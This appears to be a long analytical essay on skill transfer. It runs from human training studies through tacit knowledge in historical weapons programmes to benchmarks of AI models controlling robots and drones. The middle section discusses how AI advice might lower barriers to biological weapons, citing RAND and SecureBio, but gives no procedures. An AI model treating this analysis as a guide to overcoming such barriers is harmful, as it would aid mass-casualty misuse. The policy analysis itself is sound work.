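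*Changes in Factor Structure of a Complex Psychomotor Test as a Function of Practice* (Fleishman and Hempel, 1954) followed nearly 200 airmen as they learned to match patterns of lights with a stick and rudder pedals. Early in practice, spatial and mechanical understanding helped explain who did well. With more practice, these mattered less, while speed of movement and an ability specific to the task mattered more.

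Ackerman (1988), in *Determinants of Individual Differences During Skill Acquisition*, developed this pattern into a theory. When a task is new, people have to work out what to do, so general reasoning matters most. As they practise, how quickly they perceive and respond matters more, and once the skill is automatic, psychomotor ability limits their performance. This sequence holds for tasks that stay consistent. If a task keeps presenting new problems, reasoning continues to matter however long people practise. Much laboratory work combines the two kinds of task, since the handling becomes routine but failures continue to present new problems.

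Mental ability and motor skill are only partly separate. Ree and Carretta (1994) found that scores on tests of tracking a moving target also reflected general mental ability. A reasoning test would therefore help somewhat in choosing people for manual work, especially beginners, but it would miss much of what distinguishes experienced workers.

### When practice on a screen helps the hands

Practice on a computer can improve physical performance, and flight simulators are the clearest case. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, 1992) covers 26 experiments with enough data to analyse, 19 on jets and seven on helicopters. Jet pilots who trained in both a simulator and an aircraft consistently did better than those who trained only in an aircraft.

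Aviation researchers measure the benefit with the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (flying hours needed without the simulator − flying hours needed with it) / simulator hours

In *Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1973) gave student pilots different amounts of simulator time and recorded how many flying hours they then needed to pass their final test. Students with no simulator time needed about 45 hours. Three hours in the simulator reduced this to about 40, saving roughly 1.7 flying hours per simulator hour. Eleven hours reduced it only to about 38, saving roughly 0.7 flying hours per simulator hour. The simulator was a very good substitute for only part of the flight training, and even the students who used it most still needed dozens of hours in the air.

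A simulator is close to an aircraft on most of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. The pilot uses similar controls in response to similar instruments, for the same purpose. A computer game is further away, so transfer from a game to flight is more surprising. In *Transfer of Skill from a Computer Game Trainer to Flight*, Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994) gave cadets in the Israeli Air Force flight school ten hours of training on Space Fortress, a game in which players must steer a ship, shoot at a fortress and watch for mines at the same time. The game looked little like flying, but the researchers had chosen it because it placed similar demands on attention. Cadets who had played the game went on to score higher on test flights than a matched group who had not, and more of them completed the flight programme. The air force then added the game to its regular training.

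This is probably the strongest evidence that a game can improve a demanding physical skill, but it comes from a few dozen cadets, and the comparison group played no game. By the standard that Gobet and Sala apply to memory training, that group should have done another demanding activity that they also expected to help. Without one, part of the benefit may have come from confidence or extra effort. *Performance Gains from Directed Training Do Not Transfer to Untrained Tasks* (Lee, Boot and colleagues, 2012) later reported that result for volunteers trained on Space Fortress. The study measured transfer mostly with other computer tasks rather than in an aircraft, so it weakens the case for a general improvement in attention more than the case for a benefit to pilots.

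The best-known study in surgery is much weaker than it appears from its headline numbers. *The Impact of Video Games on Training Surgeons in the 21st Century* (Rosser, Lynch and colleagues, 2007) covered 33 surgeons on a course in keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts while watching a screen. Those who had at some time played video games for more than three hours a week made 37% fewer errors in the course's drills and finished them 27% faster than those who had never played.

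However, Rosser and colleagues did not assign anyone to play games. People with quick hands and good spatial judgement may enjoy games more and also make better surgeons, in which case the study found a way to select surgeons rather than train them. The surgeons also reported their own past play, and the drills involved no patients. Other researchers have since run small randomised trials of games for surgical trainees. Some found benefits, but mostly on surgical simulators, so it is unclear how much would carry over to an operation.

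In all these cases, the screen task shared specific demands with the physical one, such as steering with a hand control or judging depth from a flat picture. None of them shows that practicing abstract reasoning improves manual skill.

### Applying the human findings to AI

Benchmark scores, like an employer's test results, are useful for choosing between candidates but not for predicting the effects of training. They are probably less informative than employers' tests, because employers usually test people who have not spent years practising that particular test, whereas AI developers train their models heavily on mathematics and code. Such a model resembles the coached trainees in the college example. Its maths score may accurately measure its maths ability but predict its other abilities much less well than it would without that training. The language model experiments described earlier,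 in which two copies had similar maths scores but very different general language scores, fit this pattern.

The finding of zero far transfer in people can't be assumed to hold for models. Cognitive training adds a few weeks of one activity to years of earlier learning, while a large language model's training covers more subjects than any person could study and includes textbooks, computer code and written accounts of laboratory work. Schooling is a closer comparison than memory exercises, and it does raise scores on a wide range of tests. But it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in models, because there is no way to scale Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's few IQ points per year of schooling to the amount of text in a model's training data.

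The older idea that transfer depends on shared elements is more useful here than any effect size. It implies that a maths or coding score should predict physical performance less well as robot control moves from written programs, which resemble other code, towards direct control of movement. This prediction comes from research on people, and only robot tests can confirm it.

The analogy between people and models is weakest for physical skills. Everyone in these studies had already spent about two decades seeing, gripping and moving things, so any correlation between reasoning scores and manual performance was found among people who all had this experience. A model trained on text has none of it, and one trained on images and video has been trained on recordings of movement but has not carried it out. The correlation could be much lower among models, because a model can reason very well and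 still lack a basic physical skill that every healthy adult has.

When a model advises a person, findings about people apply directly, because the person doing the physical work already has decades of experience in the physical world. Gick and Holyoak's result suggests that advice could help a lot, because many people may already know something that would solve their problem but fail to see that it applies. A model trained on a wide range of text could point this out in a sentence. Ackerman's theory suggests that such advice would help most while a beginner is still working out what to do, and later when something unexpected goes wrong. It would help less with steadiness or touch, which a person still has to acquire through practice.

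Studies of people are also no guide to how long a model's physical weakness would last. An adult's abilities change slowly, so an employer can treat a test result as fairly stable. A developer, however, can train a model on large amounts of robot data within months and copy what it learns to every robot of the same design. A low correlation between maths and physical skill in this year's models might therefore soon be out of date.

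## Hands-on knowledge in the history of weapons programmes

Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed because they did not see that something they already knew would help. People who study laboratories have described another obstacle: documents leave out some of what difficult physical work requires. Someone could read everything on a subject, understand it and still be unable to do the work. This matters for AI advisers because a language model learns largely from documents and gives its advice in words.

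The physical chemist Michael Polanyi is the scientist most closely associated with the idea of tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), he argued that scientists rely on traditions, learned practices and unstated standards as well as explicit methods. Explicit knowledge, in a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is what people can put into "words or symbols" and therefore store, copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put into that form, and much of the argument over AI concerns whether they could.

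### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, and laboratories elsewhere tried to copy it. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet of the people Collins spoke to, several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one, and even then they often failed at first.

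In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that the written accounts left out how short the wire from the capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be. People who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A long wire has a high inductance, meaning it resists rapid changes in current, so the laser would not work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

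The shape of the electrodes caused trouble too. One laboratory received equations for the shape, got the impression that it had to be very precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked.

The lessons to keep the wire short and not to worry about precision can each be stated in a sentence. Nobody had written them down, partly because the builders did not yet understand their own lasers and partly because they were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. The definition of tacit knowledge in Collins (2001) covers both situations, since it includes abilities that scientists "have not" put into words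 as well as those they cannot.

Collins left open the possibility of copying the laser from documents, because a laboratory might reinvent it without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory built the more complex version no more than six months after the Canadians.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to extend the argument to the atomic bomb. They concluded that if all design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, nuclear weapons would have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. A country that wanted them later would have to reinvent part of the technology rather than copy it.

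Their article for The Independent gives an example of theorists misjudging physical work. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory, arguing that designing a bomb was too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Still, nobody there had built a bomb before, and the laboratory tested a working one in 1945, about two years after it opened. A lack of tacit knowledge can therefore be a serious but temporary obstacle, at least for a well-funded organisation with excellent staff.

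Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biodefence, argues that know-how matters even more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because nuclear materials behave predictably, whereas living organisms change and are sensitive to handling. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) and her 2014 book of the same name draw on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. The table uses figures from the book, as extracted in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

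| Programme | Length | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Several well-known agents in a variety of bombs, but only exploratory work on engineered ones |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs and no missiles |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
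| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Kathleen Vogel made a related criticism of threat assessments in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), arguing that analysts give too much weight to technology and too little to the social conditions in which people use it, according to a set of book reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues (*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, 2016). Vogel's more recent *AI and bio threat assessments* describes newer worries, including language models that could give more people the information to work with dangerous pathogens.

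#### The Soviet programme

The best evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge comes from a transfer within the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had thousands of people at hundreds of facilities and did not lack staff or money. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent it to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan for production. The staff there received samples and extensive written instructions but could not produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the original designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, bringing the total to five.

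This is more informative than the programme's total budget, because Stepnogorsk already had the documents, the materials and a professional workforce. But the programme was badly organised. The authorities avoided creating links between facilities to limit what any one person knew. They punished failure severely, and some staff reported false results to protect themselves. Part of the delay and waste may therefore have come from secrecy and fear rather than from a lack of knowledge that nobody could write down.

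It is also unclear how far the programme failed. In the reviews collected by Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complains that the book never defines success. Anthrax that leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town, yet the book dates large-scale testing of "the anthrax weapon" to the late 1980s. The programme could nearly cause a catastrophe by accident and still fall short of what its military customers wanted. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wonders how such a troubled organisation produced anything useful, and thinks its record is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons.

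#### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is closer to the small groups that people worry about today. It staffed its weapons work by loyalty rather than scientific competence, and its leaders interfered in the research and punished failure. When the group moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, it lost some of its know-how. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually speculated that American claims that biological weapons were easy to make had been a ploy to mislead terrorists.

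Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that missing know-how and poor organisation hold back small programmes much as they do large ones, and that secrecy makes both problems worse. However, Aum released a chemical nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The same leaders oversaw its chemical and biological efforts, so the difference in results gives some support to the claim that living organisms are especially hard to work with. The attack also shows that a badly run group can overcome some technical obstacles and kill people.

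### What a text-based adviser could supply

Words can replace some kinds of tacit knowledge better than others. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguishes three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could put into words but that usually remains unspoken or hard to find. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to people who work together, and it may be spread so widely that none of them has all of it.

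A text-based adviser should be most useful for the weak kind. For example, a model with some knowledge of physics could bring up the length of the laser's wire or explain why it mattered. Unlike an article, a model can answer a reader's questions and respond to a description of what went wrong. Information technology was already having some of this effect before language models, as Revill and Jefferson argued in 2014.

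Even here, a model's help has limits. When the British laboratories were copying the laser, some builders thought inductance was insignificant, so a model trained on the articles of the time would have had to infer its importance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners may be unable to tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that instructions written for one laboratory need adapting to the equipment, materials and skills of another. A beginner may also fail to report the detail that would have revealed the problem.

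Somatic knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, comes from physical practice. An adviser can explain what to practise and suggest why an attempt failed, but it cannot practise for the learner. Automated laboratories might remove the need for some of this skill, although someone still has to set up the machines and deal with their faults.

It is harder to judge whether a model could supply communal knowledge. A model trained on many subjects could do the work of some of a team's specialists, which might help someone working alone a great deal. But teams also develop routines and shared expectations during a project, and these can't be in a model's training data because they don't exist beforehand. A model that worked on a project from start to finish could record them, so that less know-how would be lost when people left. It would help less with distrust between colleagues or a leader who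 punishes bad news.

### How long the skills take to learn

SecureBio objects to treating a lack of laboratory experience as a dependable safeguard, because knowledge that is hard to put into words does not always take long to acquire. Jia and colleagues, who draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, arrange the relevant skills by how long they take to learn.

| Skill | Typical time to learn |
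|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Completing a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common, documented failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for beginners, but they object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything in the table, which makes the basic skills seem as difficult as the expert ones. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer biological systems.

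These figures show that basic laboratory skills are common, but most of the people counted had teachers, working equipment and procedures already tested by others. A person working alone and in secret would have none of these advantages. The learning times are also estimates by experienced scientists, not experimental measurements.

The central disagreement is about which skills a harmful project would need. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. If so, years of expert experience would be irrelevant to that path, and we could learn little about it from the Soviet engineers' difficulties. But if even one essential step required diagnosing an undocumented failure, a beginner could learn everything in the first three rows and still get stuck. At Stepnogorsk, much of the delay involved adapting a process to a new site, which is the fourth row.

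The two sides also consider different outcomes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is mainly concerned with usable weapons, which have to be produced in quantity, kept stable and delivered, while Jia and colleagues consider any use of biology to cause serious harm. Hymans's criticism applies here, because a barrier to building a reliable military weapon may not prevent a disaster.

### RAND's challenge

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that threat assessments should stop assuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They divide difficult technical work into "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that language models can describe these elements in words.

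Their main historical case is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no real scientific training who learned from internet sources how to make explosives and built a bomb in 2011. According to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they consider Breivik's work more complex than the laboratory operations for handling animal viruses. As a test case, they also asked three models from 2024 about producing live poliovirus, and judged the guidance accurate.

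The Breivik case is strong evidence that complex technical work does not always require an apprenticeship, but weaker evidence that it requires no tacit knowledge. Breivik repeatedly had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems, and he may have acquired through practice know-how that others learn from colleagues. His work was also in chemistry, and Aum's record suggests that success in chemistry does not always carry over to biology.

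The conversations with models can show that a model gives accurate instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them. Brent and McKelvey's claim that the models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons therefore goes beyond this evidence. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that a model will leave out everything a published article leaves out. Brent and McKelvey recommend benchmarks that test each element of success, though they acknowledged in their June 2025 working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, that it might already be too late to introduce them.

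### How much the historical cases can show

There are too few known programmes to estimate a success rate. Even if each of the five in the first table had an independent 45% chance of success, all five would fail outright about 5% of the time (0.55^5). The actual programmes did not all fail outright, and a superpower's programme is not comparable with a cult's.

Secrecy makes the sample worse, because researchers know most about programmes that ended, that investigators exposed, or whose members later agreed to talk. The sample would miss successful programmes that stayed hidden, but also small groups that gave up after a few weeks. We therefore can't tell whether the known cases make success look too rare or too common.

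Writers also choose their examples after they know how they turned out. Breivik attracts attention because his bomb worked, and there is no comparable record of everyone who tried something similar and failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's five cases leave out the American anthrax letters of 2001 and, as one reviewer noted, a primitive salmonella programme run by followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh in Oregon. Including them would shift attention from elaborate weapons to simpler attacks.

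Even with better records, the causes of failure would be hard to separate. Aum lacked expertise, worked in secret, moved its operations and had leaders who interfered, so its failure doesn't show which of these problems mattered most. The Stepnogorsk transfer is easier to interpret because the staff had documents and samples and made progress when experienced colleagues arrived. But those colleagues brought many things at once, including hands-on skill, answers to questions and the authority to change the procedure.

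None of these groups had an adviser that could answer technical questions at any hour. Their experience is good evidence that documents alone are often insufficient, but a language model is more responsive than a document and less capable than an experienced colleague in the room. The closest historical parallel may be the telephone calls between laser laboratories, which helped some builders even though the person advising them could not see the equipment. That person had usually built a working laser, however, while a model has only descriptions of building one. The historical cases can't show how much difference that makes. Researchers began to test this question directly in a 2025 trial that gave some novices in a real laboratory access to AI.

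## Tests of language models controlling robots

A model that controls a robot has to produce the right movements itself, rather than explain to a beginner how to do the task. Research on how people transfer skills between tasks suggested that coding skill would help most when the model writes a program for the robot and least when it chooses the movements directly. In July 2026 Berman and colleagues published tests that covered this whole range. They gave twelve language models control of a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a robot arm and some simple machines, nearly always in simulation.

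### Four ways to control a robot

In direct control, the model receives the machine's current state and replies with numbers that set the force of each motor. The simulator applies those forces for a moment, returns the new state, and the cycle repeats. The model had to coordinate the humanoid's 29 joints, and a small error could topple the robot unless the next command corrected it. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Without extra reasoning, current models produced 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

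In the direct-control tests on legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator while the model worked out each command. A real robot would probably have fallen over before the second command arrived. The scores therefore show what these models might do if they were much faster.

The model can instead write a Python program that converts sensor readings into motor commands. This largely avoids the speed problem, because the program runs by itself once written. The model can also train a new controller by reinforcement learning. To do so, it designs a neural network, sets the training schedule and writes a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. A computer then runs simulated attempts and adjusts the network to raise the score. The models had an hour and a half to do this for simple machines and four hours for legged robots.

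At the highest level, the language model supervises a pretrained controller. It steers the four-legged robot by sending a speed and a direction to the controller, which moves the legs. The arm's controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

| Task | Interface | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a four-legged robot | Motor forces | Claude Opus 4.6 could keep it balanced but could not stand it up |
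| Balance a four-legged robot | Written program | The best Claude models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| Stand a humanoid up | Any without a pretrained controller | No model succeeded |
| Do 40 kitchen tasks with an arm | Gripper movements, one at a time | 0 to 5.5% success |
| Steer a four-legged robot through 11 navigation tasks | Pretrained walking controller | Best score 54 out of 100 |
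| Do the same 40 kitchen tasks | Supervised VLA | Far above direct control, but below the VLA alone |

Berman and colleagues combined all the tests except navigation into one score from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4 scored lowest, at 0.115, and the later Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 0.389. The score averages very different tasks and gives partial credit, so it is not a success rate. Rankings also varied by interface. GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly at writing programs to play a pinball-like game, but it was the only model that consistently trained a good controller for the game.

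Newer models improved most consistently at the higher-level interfaces, which fits the prediction from research on people. But progress is harder to detect when almost every attempt fails, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the low-level tasks were.

The arm tests were more realistic in that Berman and colleagues didn't need to pause the simulator, since an arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over. The interface was also easier, because the model only had to specify how the gripper should move and turn instead of setting motor forces. Even so, Mythos Preview had the highest success rate with only 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often but completed fewer tasks because it made more mistakes along the way. A benchmark that scored only touching and grasping would therefore have ranked Opus 4.6 above Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview completed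 more tasks.

Berman and colleagues made only a few runs on a real four-legged robot, too few to estimate success rates. None of the models steered the robot through a full lap of the office hallways. Grok 4.1 Fast sent it towards a glass door that reflected the target, and someone had to stop the robot.

### Why a pointer helped more than extra reasoning

Berman and colleagues gave the model controlling the arm a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). A compass reading also improved navigation for every model. But colouring the whole image by distance hardly helped, although it gave the model the same kind of information. The models apparently had trouble getting precise measurements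 from an image but could use them when they were provided as numbers.

Longer reasoning is one of the main ways models have improved at mathematics, but it seldom helped them control robots. Opus 4.6's navigation scores differed by only 2.6 points across several reasoning settings, and the newer models did worse on the simple machines when they reasoned more, possibly because they overcomplicated their solutions. If a model misjudges a cup's position by a few centimetres, it can't fix the error by reasoning longer from the wrong position. Long planning may also slow a model's reactions.

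However, GPT-5.4 controlled legged robots better with more reasoning, and Mythos Preview's navigation score rose from 40 at its lowest reasoning setting to 54 at its highest. A model may therefore have to perceive a scene fairly well before reasoning about it helps.

On the simple machines, old and new models usually did about equally well on their first attempts, but the new ones learned more from failure and improved much more on later attempts. That improvement took several tries, which may not be possible when a robot is handling something fragile or dangerous. What the models learned was also narrow. Mythos Preview learned to plan a route through a short hallway after one practice run, but after 20 practice runs it had not completed a longer course.

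### Supervising a trained controller

In the VLA tests, the trained controller proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On the 40 standard kitchen tasks, every language model did worse than the VLA alone. On three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself, the best language models sometimes succeeded.

Both results are possible for the same supervisor. Let p be the VLA's success rate by itself, h the chance that the supervisor spoils an attempt that would have succeeded, and r the chance that it rescues an attempt that would have failed. Then:

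success with supervision = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

Suppose that h and r are both 20%. If the VLA succeeds 90% of the time alone, supervision lowers that to 74%, because there are many good attempts to spoil and few bad ones to rescue. To break even, the supervisor would have to be nine times as likely to rescue a bad attempt as to spoil a good one. If the VLA never succeeds alone, the same supervisor raises the success rate from 0 to 20%.

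Mythos Preview was the only model that completed a substantial share of the new tasks, but it did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the familiar ones because it overrode the VLA too often. Each model made only 36 attempts at the new tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The new-task results may still be more relevant to judging danger, since someone who wanted to misuse a robot might well need it to do something its developer had not trained it to do.

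### Programming a robot dog and a drone

The first phase of Project Fetch, in August 2025, tested how much a model helped people control a robot, whereas the earlier tests in this section measured models by themselves. Ilie and colleagues randomly divided eight Anthropic researchers into two teams of four, gave one team access to Claude, and asked both to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long.

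Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, partly because some of the online instructions were wrong. These instructions misled the team without Claude, which eventually needed a hint from the organisers, though it was faster at some of the later programming. Each condition had only one team, so the experiment can't separate Claude's effect from differences between the teams. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have been unusually disruptive.

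Before that experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 had failed to do the tasks by itself because, like the team without Claude, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do most of the tasks. Ilie and colleagues report that it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both teams had completed, while the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. A researcher only had to plug in the laptop, enter the first prompt and approve the model's commands.

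Nearly all the time saved was in programming, such as reading the camera and detecting the ball, and the robot could already walk. Opus 4.7 positioned the robot behind the ball but could not control it well enough to bring the ball back. People had done this by steering the robot by hand, but neither team had written a program that could. The newsletter Import AI (2026) took the result as a sign that larger general-purpose models could make real robots more capable. In this test, coding skill removed one serious obstacle to using the robot but did not solve the main physical task.

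Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* had a similar result on a more worrying task, in which a drone had to find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs split the task into five parts and wrote a reference program for each with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, matched or beat the reference programs on recognising the person, following them, locating the drone and planning a path. It reached only about 47% of the reference score on building a map of the office from video. When a real drone ran Fable 5's programs, it followed people more closely than it did with the reference version, but it flew into a wall that the map showed as a doorway.

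The drone needed all five parts to work, so Fable 5's passes on four of them did not produce a working system. Better mapping alone could suddenly make the whole task possible. Fable 5's four passes were each the best of ten runs, and its average run passed on only three parts.

### Human-made building blocks

How far coding skill carries over to robots also depends on which commands the model can use. *CaP-X* (2026) provides simulated robot tasks in which models write the control code, and it varies how much ready-made code they have. At the easiest level, a model could call a command such as "grasp this object and lift it". At the hardest, it had to separate the object from the background, work out its distance, choose a grip and calculate the joint angles, using a separate tool for each step.

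According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, researchers tested 12 models on seven tasks, from lifting a cube to coordinating two arms. Success fell sharply when they removed high-level commands that people had designed, and no model matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. A model's score with those commands therefore partly measures the designers' work.

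However, models can make some of these building blocks themselves. The researchers built an agent that saved useful functions from its successful programs, generated nine candidate programs at a time and read a written description of what had changed after each attempt. It matched or beat human-written code on four of the seven tasks while using only the low-level tools. The written descriptions were important because giving models the raw camera images had made their programs worse. The pointer was similarly important for Berman and colleagues' arm.

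*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) classified the failures of robot programs before and after two rounds of feedback. Program bugs fell from 3% of failures to none, while failures to place an object properly rose from 31% to 39%. That share rose because the improved programs got further before they failed, not because placing got worse. Bugs caused few failures even before the feedback, so better coding, in the narrow sense of writing programs without bugs, could not have prevented many failures.

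### Questions about the physical world

Predicting robot performance from questions answered on a computer would be much cheaper than testing robots. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,092 questions for *RoboBench*, based mainly on recordings of real robots. A model might have to plan the steps of a task, choose the best place to grip an object, or explain why an attempt failed. They tested 18 models and found weaknesses in all these areas. They also report that scores on perception and choosing grip points strongly predicted how well VLAs performed on a separate manipulation benchmark.

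This is good evidence that a digital test can be informative about physical skill when its questions closely match the physical task. But the evidence comes from VLAs, which are general models trained further on robot data. It shows which models are good starting points for that training, and a language model without it might perform quite differently.

A digital test of physical understanding can also give a misleading score. In *QuantiPhy* (2025), models watch videos and estimate the size, speed or acceleration of objects. They are given one true measurement, such as the width of a pool ball, and must work out the rest from the images. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026) reports that models often seemed to rely on remembered facts instead. They gave reasonable answers even without the video, and did badly when told to assume that a car was 6,000 metres long and asked for its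 width. A model that knows the usual sizes of objects can get many of these questions right without measuring anything, but a robot handling a cup needs to know where that cup is.

### Models released since July 2026

The 5.5% success rate for direct control of an arm was badly out of date within about three months. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on several sets of robot tasks. One set, LIBERO-Plus, is based on the benchmark that Berman and colleagues took their kitchen tasks from. The comparison column gives results for models trained on robot data.

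| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Trained robot model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (one simulated arm) | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two simulated arms) | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| RoboDojo (42 varied simulated tasks) | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| RoboCasa GR1 (simulated humanoid with fingered hands) | 19.0% | 60.5% |
| LIBERO-GeoMotion (exact positions and rotations) | 11.1% | – |
| Real robot | 40% | – |

Part of the rise from 5.5% to 83.5% came from the set-up. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the position and lens settings of the cameras, along with examples of successful movements. On five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, it succeeded in 64% of attempts without examples and 86% with the fullest set. On four others, it succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with camera images alone. Even that result was far above 5.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from the model.

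GPT-6 Astra also judged distance from images reasonably well, with average errors between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres in three examples. Its estimates were much better than the guesswork in *QuantiPhy*, but an error of three centimetres can still make a gripper miss a handle.

Most of these tests also used a fairly high-level form of direct control. The model chose the gripper's position and angle, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. When models set the joints themselves in *Embo-Harness* (2026), the success rate was 20%. Humanoids were harder still. On the easier tasks in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra earned no credit with humanoids, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded only at kicking a football, which it did while the robot was falling over.

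#### Understanding the task and doing it

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on the same simulated tasks with the same controls. The models scored 86–99% on tasks that mainly required following an instruction, such as picking up the block of the right colour. They scored 39–47% on more demanding manipulation tasks, compared with 63–66% for the best specialised robot models.

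Among the four general models, instruction-following and manipulation scores correlate at 0.78, but with so few models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this closely about one time in six. Including the four specialised robot models in the same table changes the correlation to −0.54, because they are worse at following instructions but better at manipulation. A score that roughly ranks general models by manipulation skill can therefore put systems in the wrong order when the comparison includes specialised ones. The instruction-following tasks also involved moving objects, so a purely digital exam might predict manipulation less well.

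In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) classified individual failed actions by GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks to find the cause of the failures. The model had to state its immediate aim before each action. Only 0.2% of failures involved acting on the wrong object or in the wrong order relative to that aim. On most benchmarks, the most common failure was a failed grasp, usually because the gripper closed slightly too high, too low or to one side.

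The 0.2% figure probably overstates the model's understanding, because choosing the wrong object and then picking it up as planned would not count as this error. Still, the pattern of missed grasps is clear, and GPT-6 Astra often recovered from them. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. It recovered much less often when it had to line up two parts precisely, eventually fixing only about one in three such failures.

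#### Results on real arms

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test on real hardware. Nine general-purpose models controlled a pair of robot arms in six tasks, with 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. The strongest models averaged 45–48%, including partial credit, but rarely completed a whole task. Most were still making progress when they ran out of actions, unless they had made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

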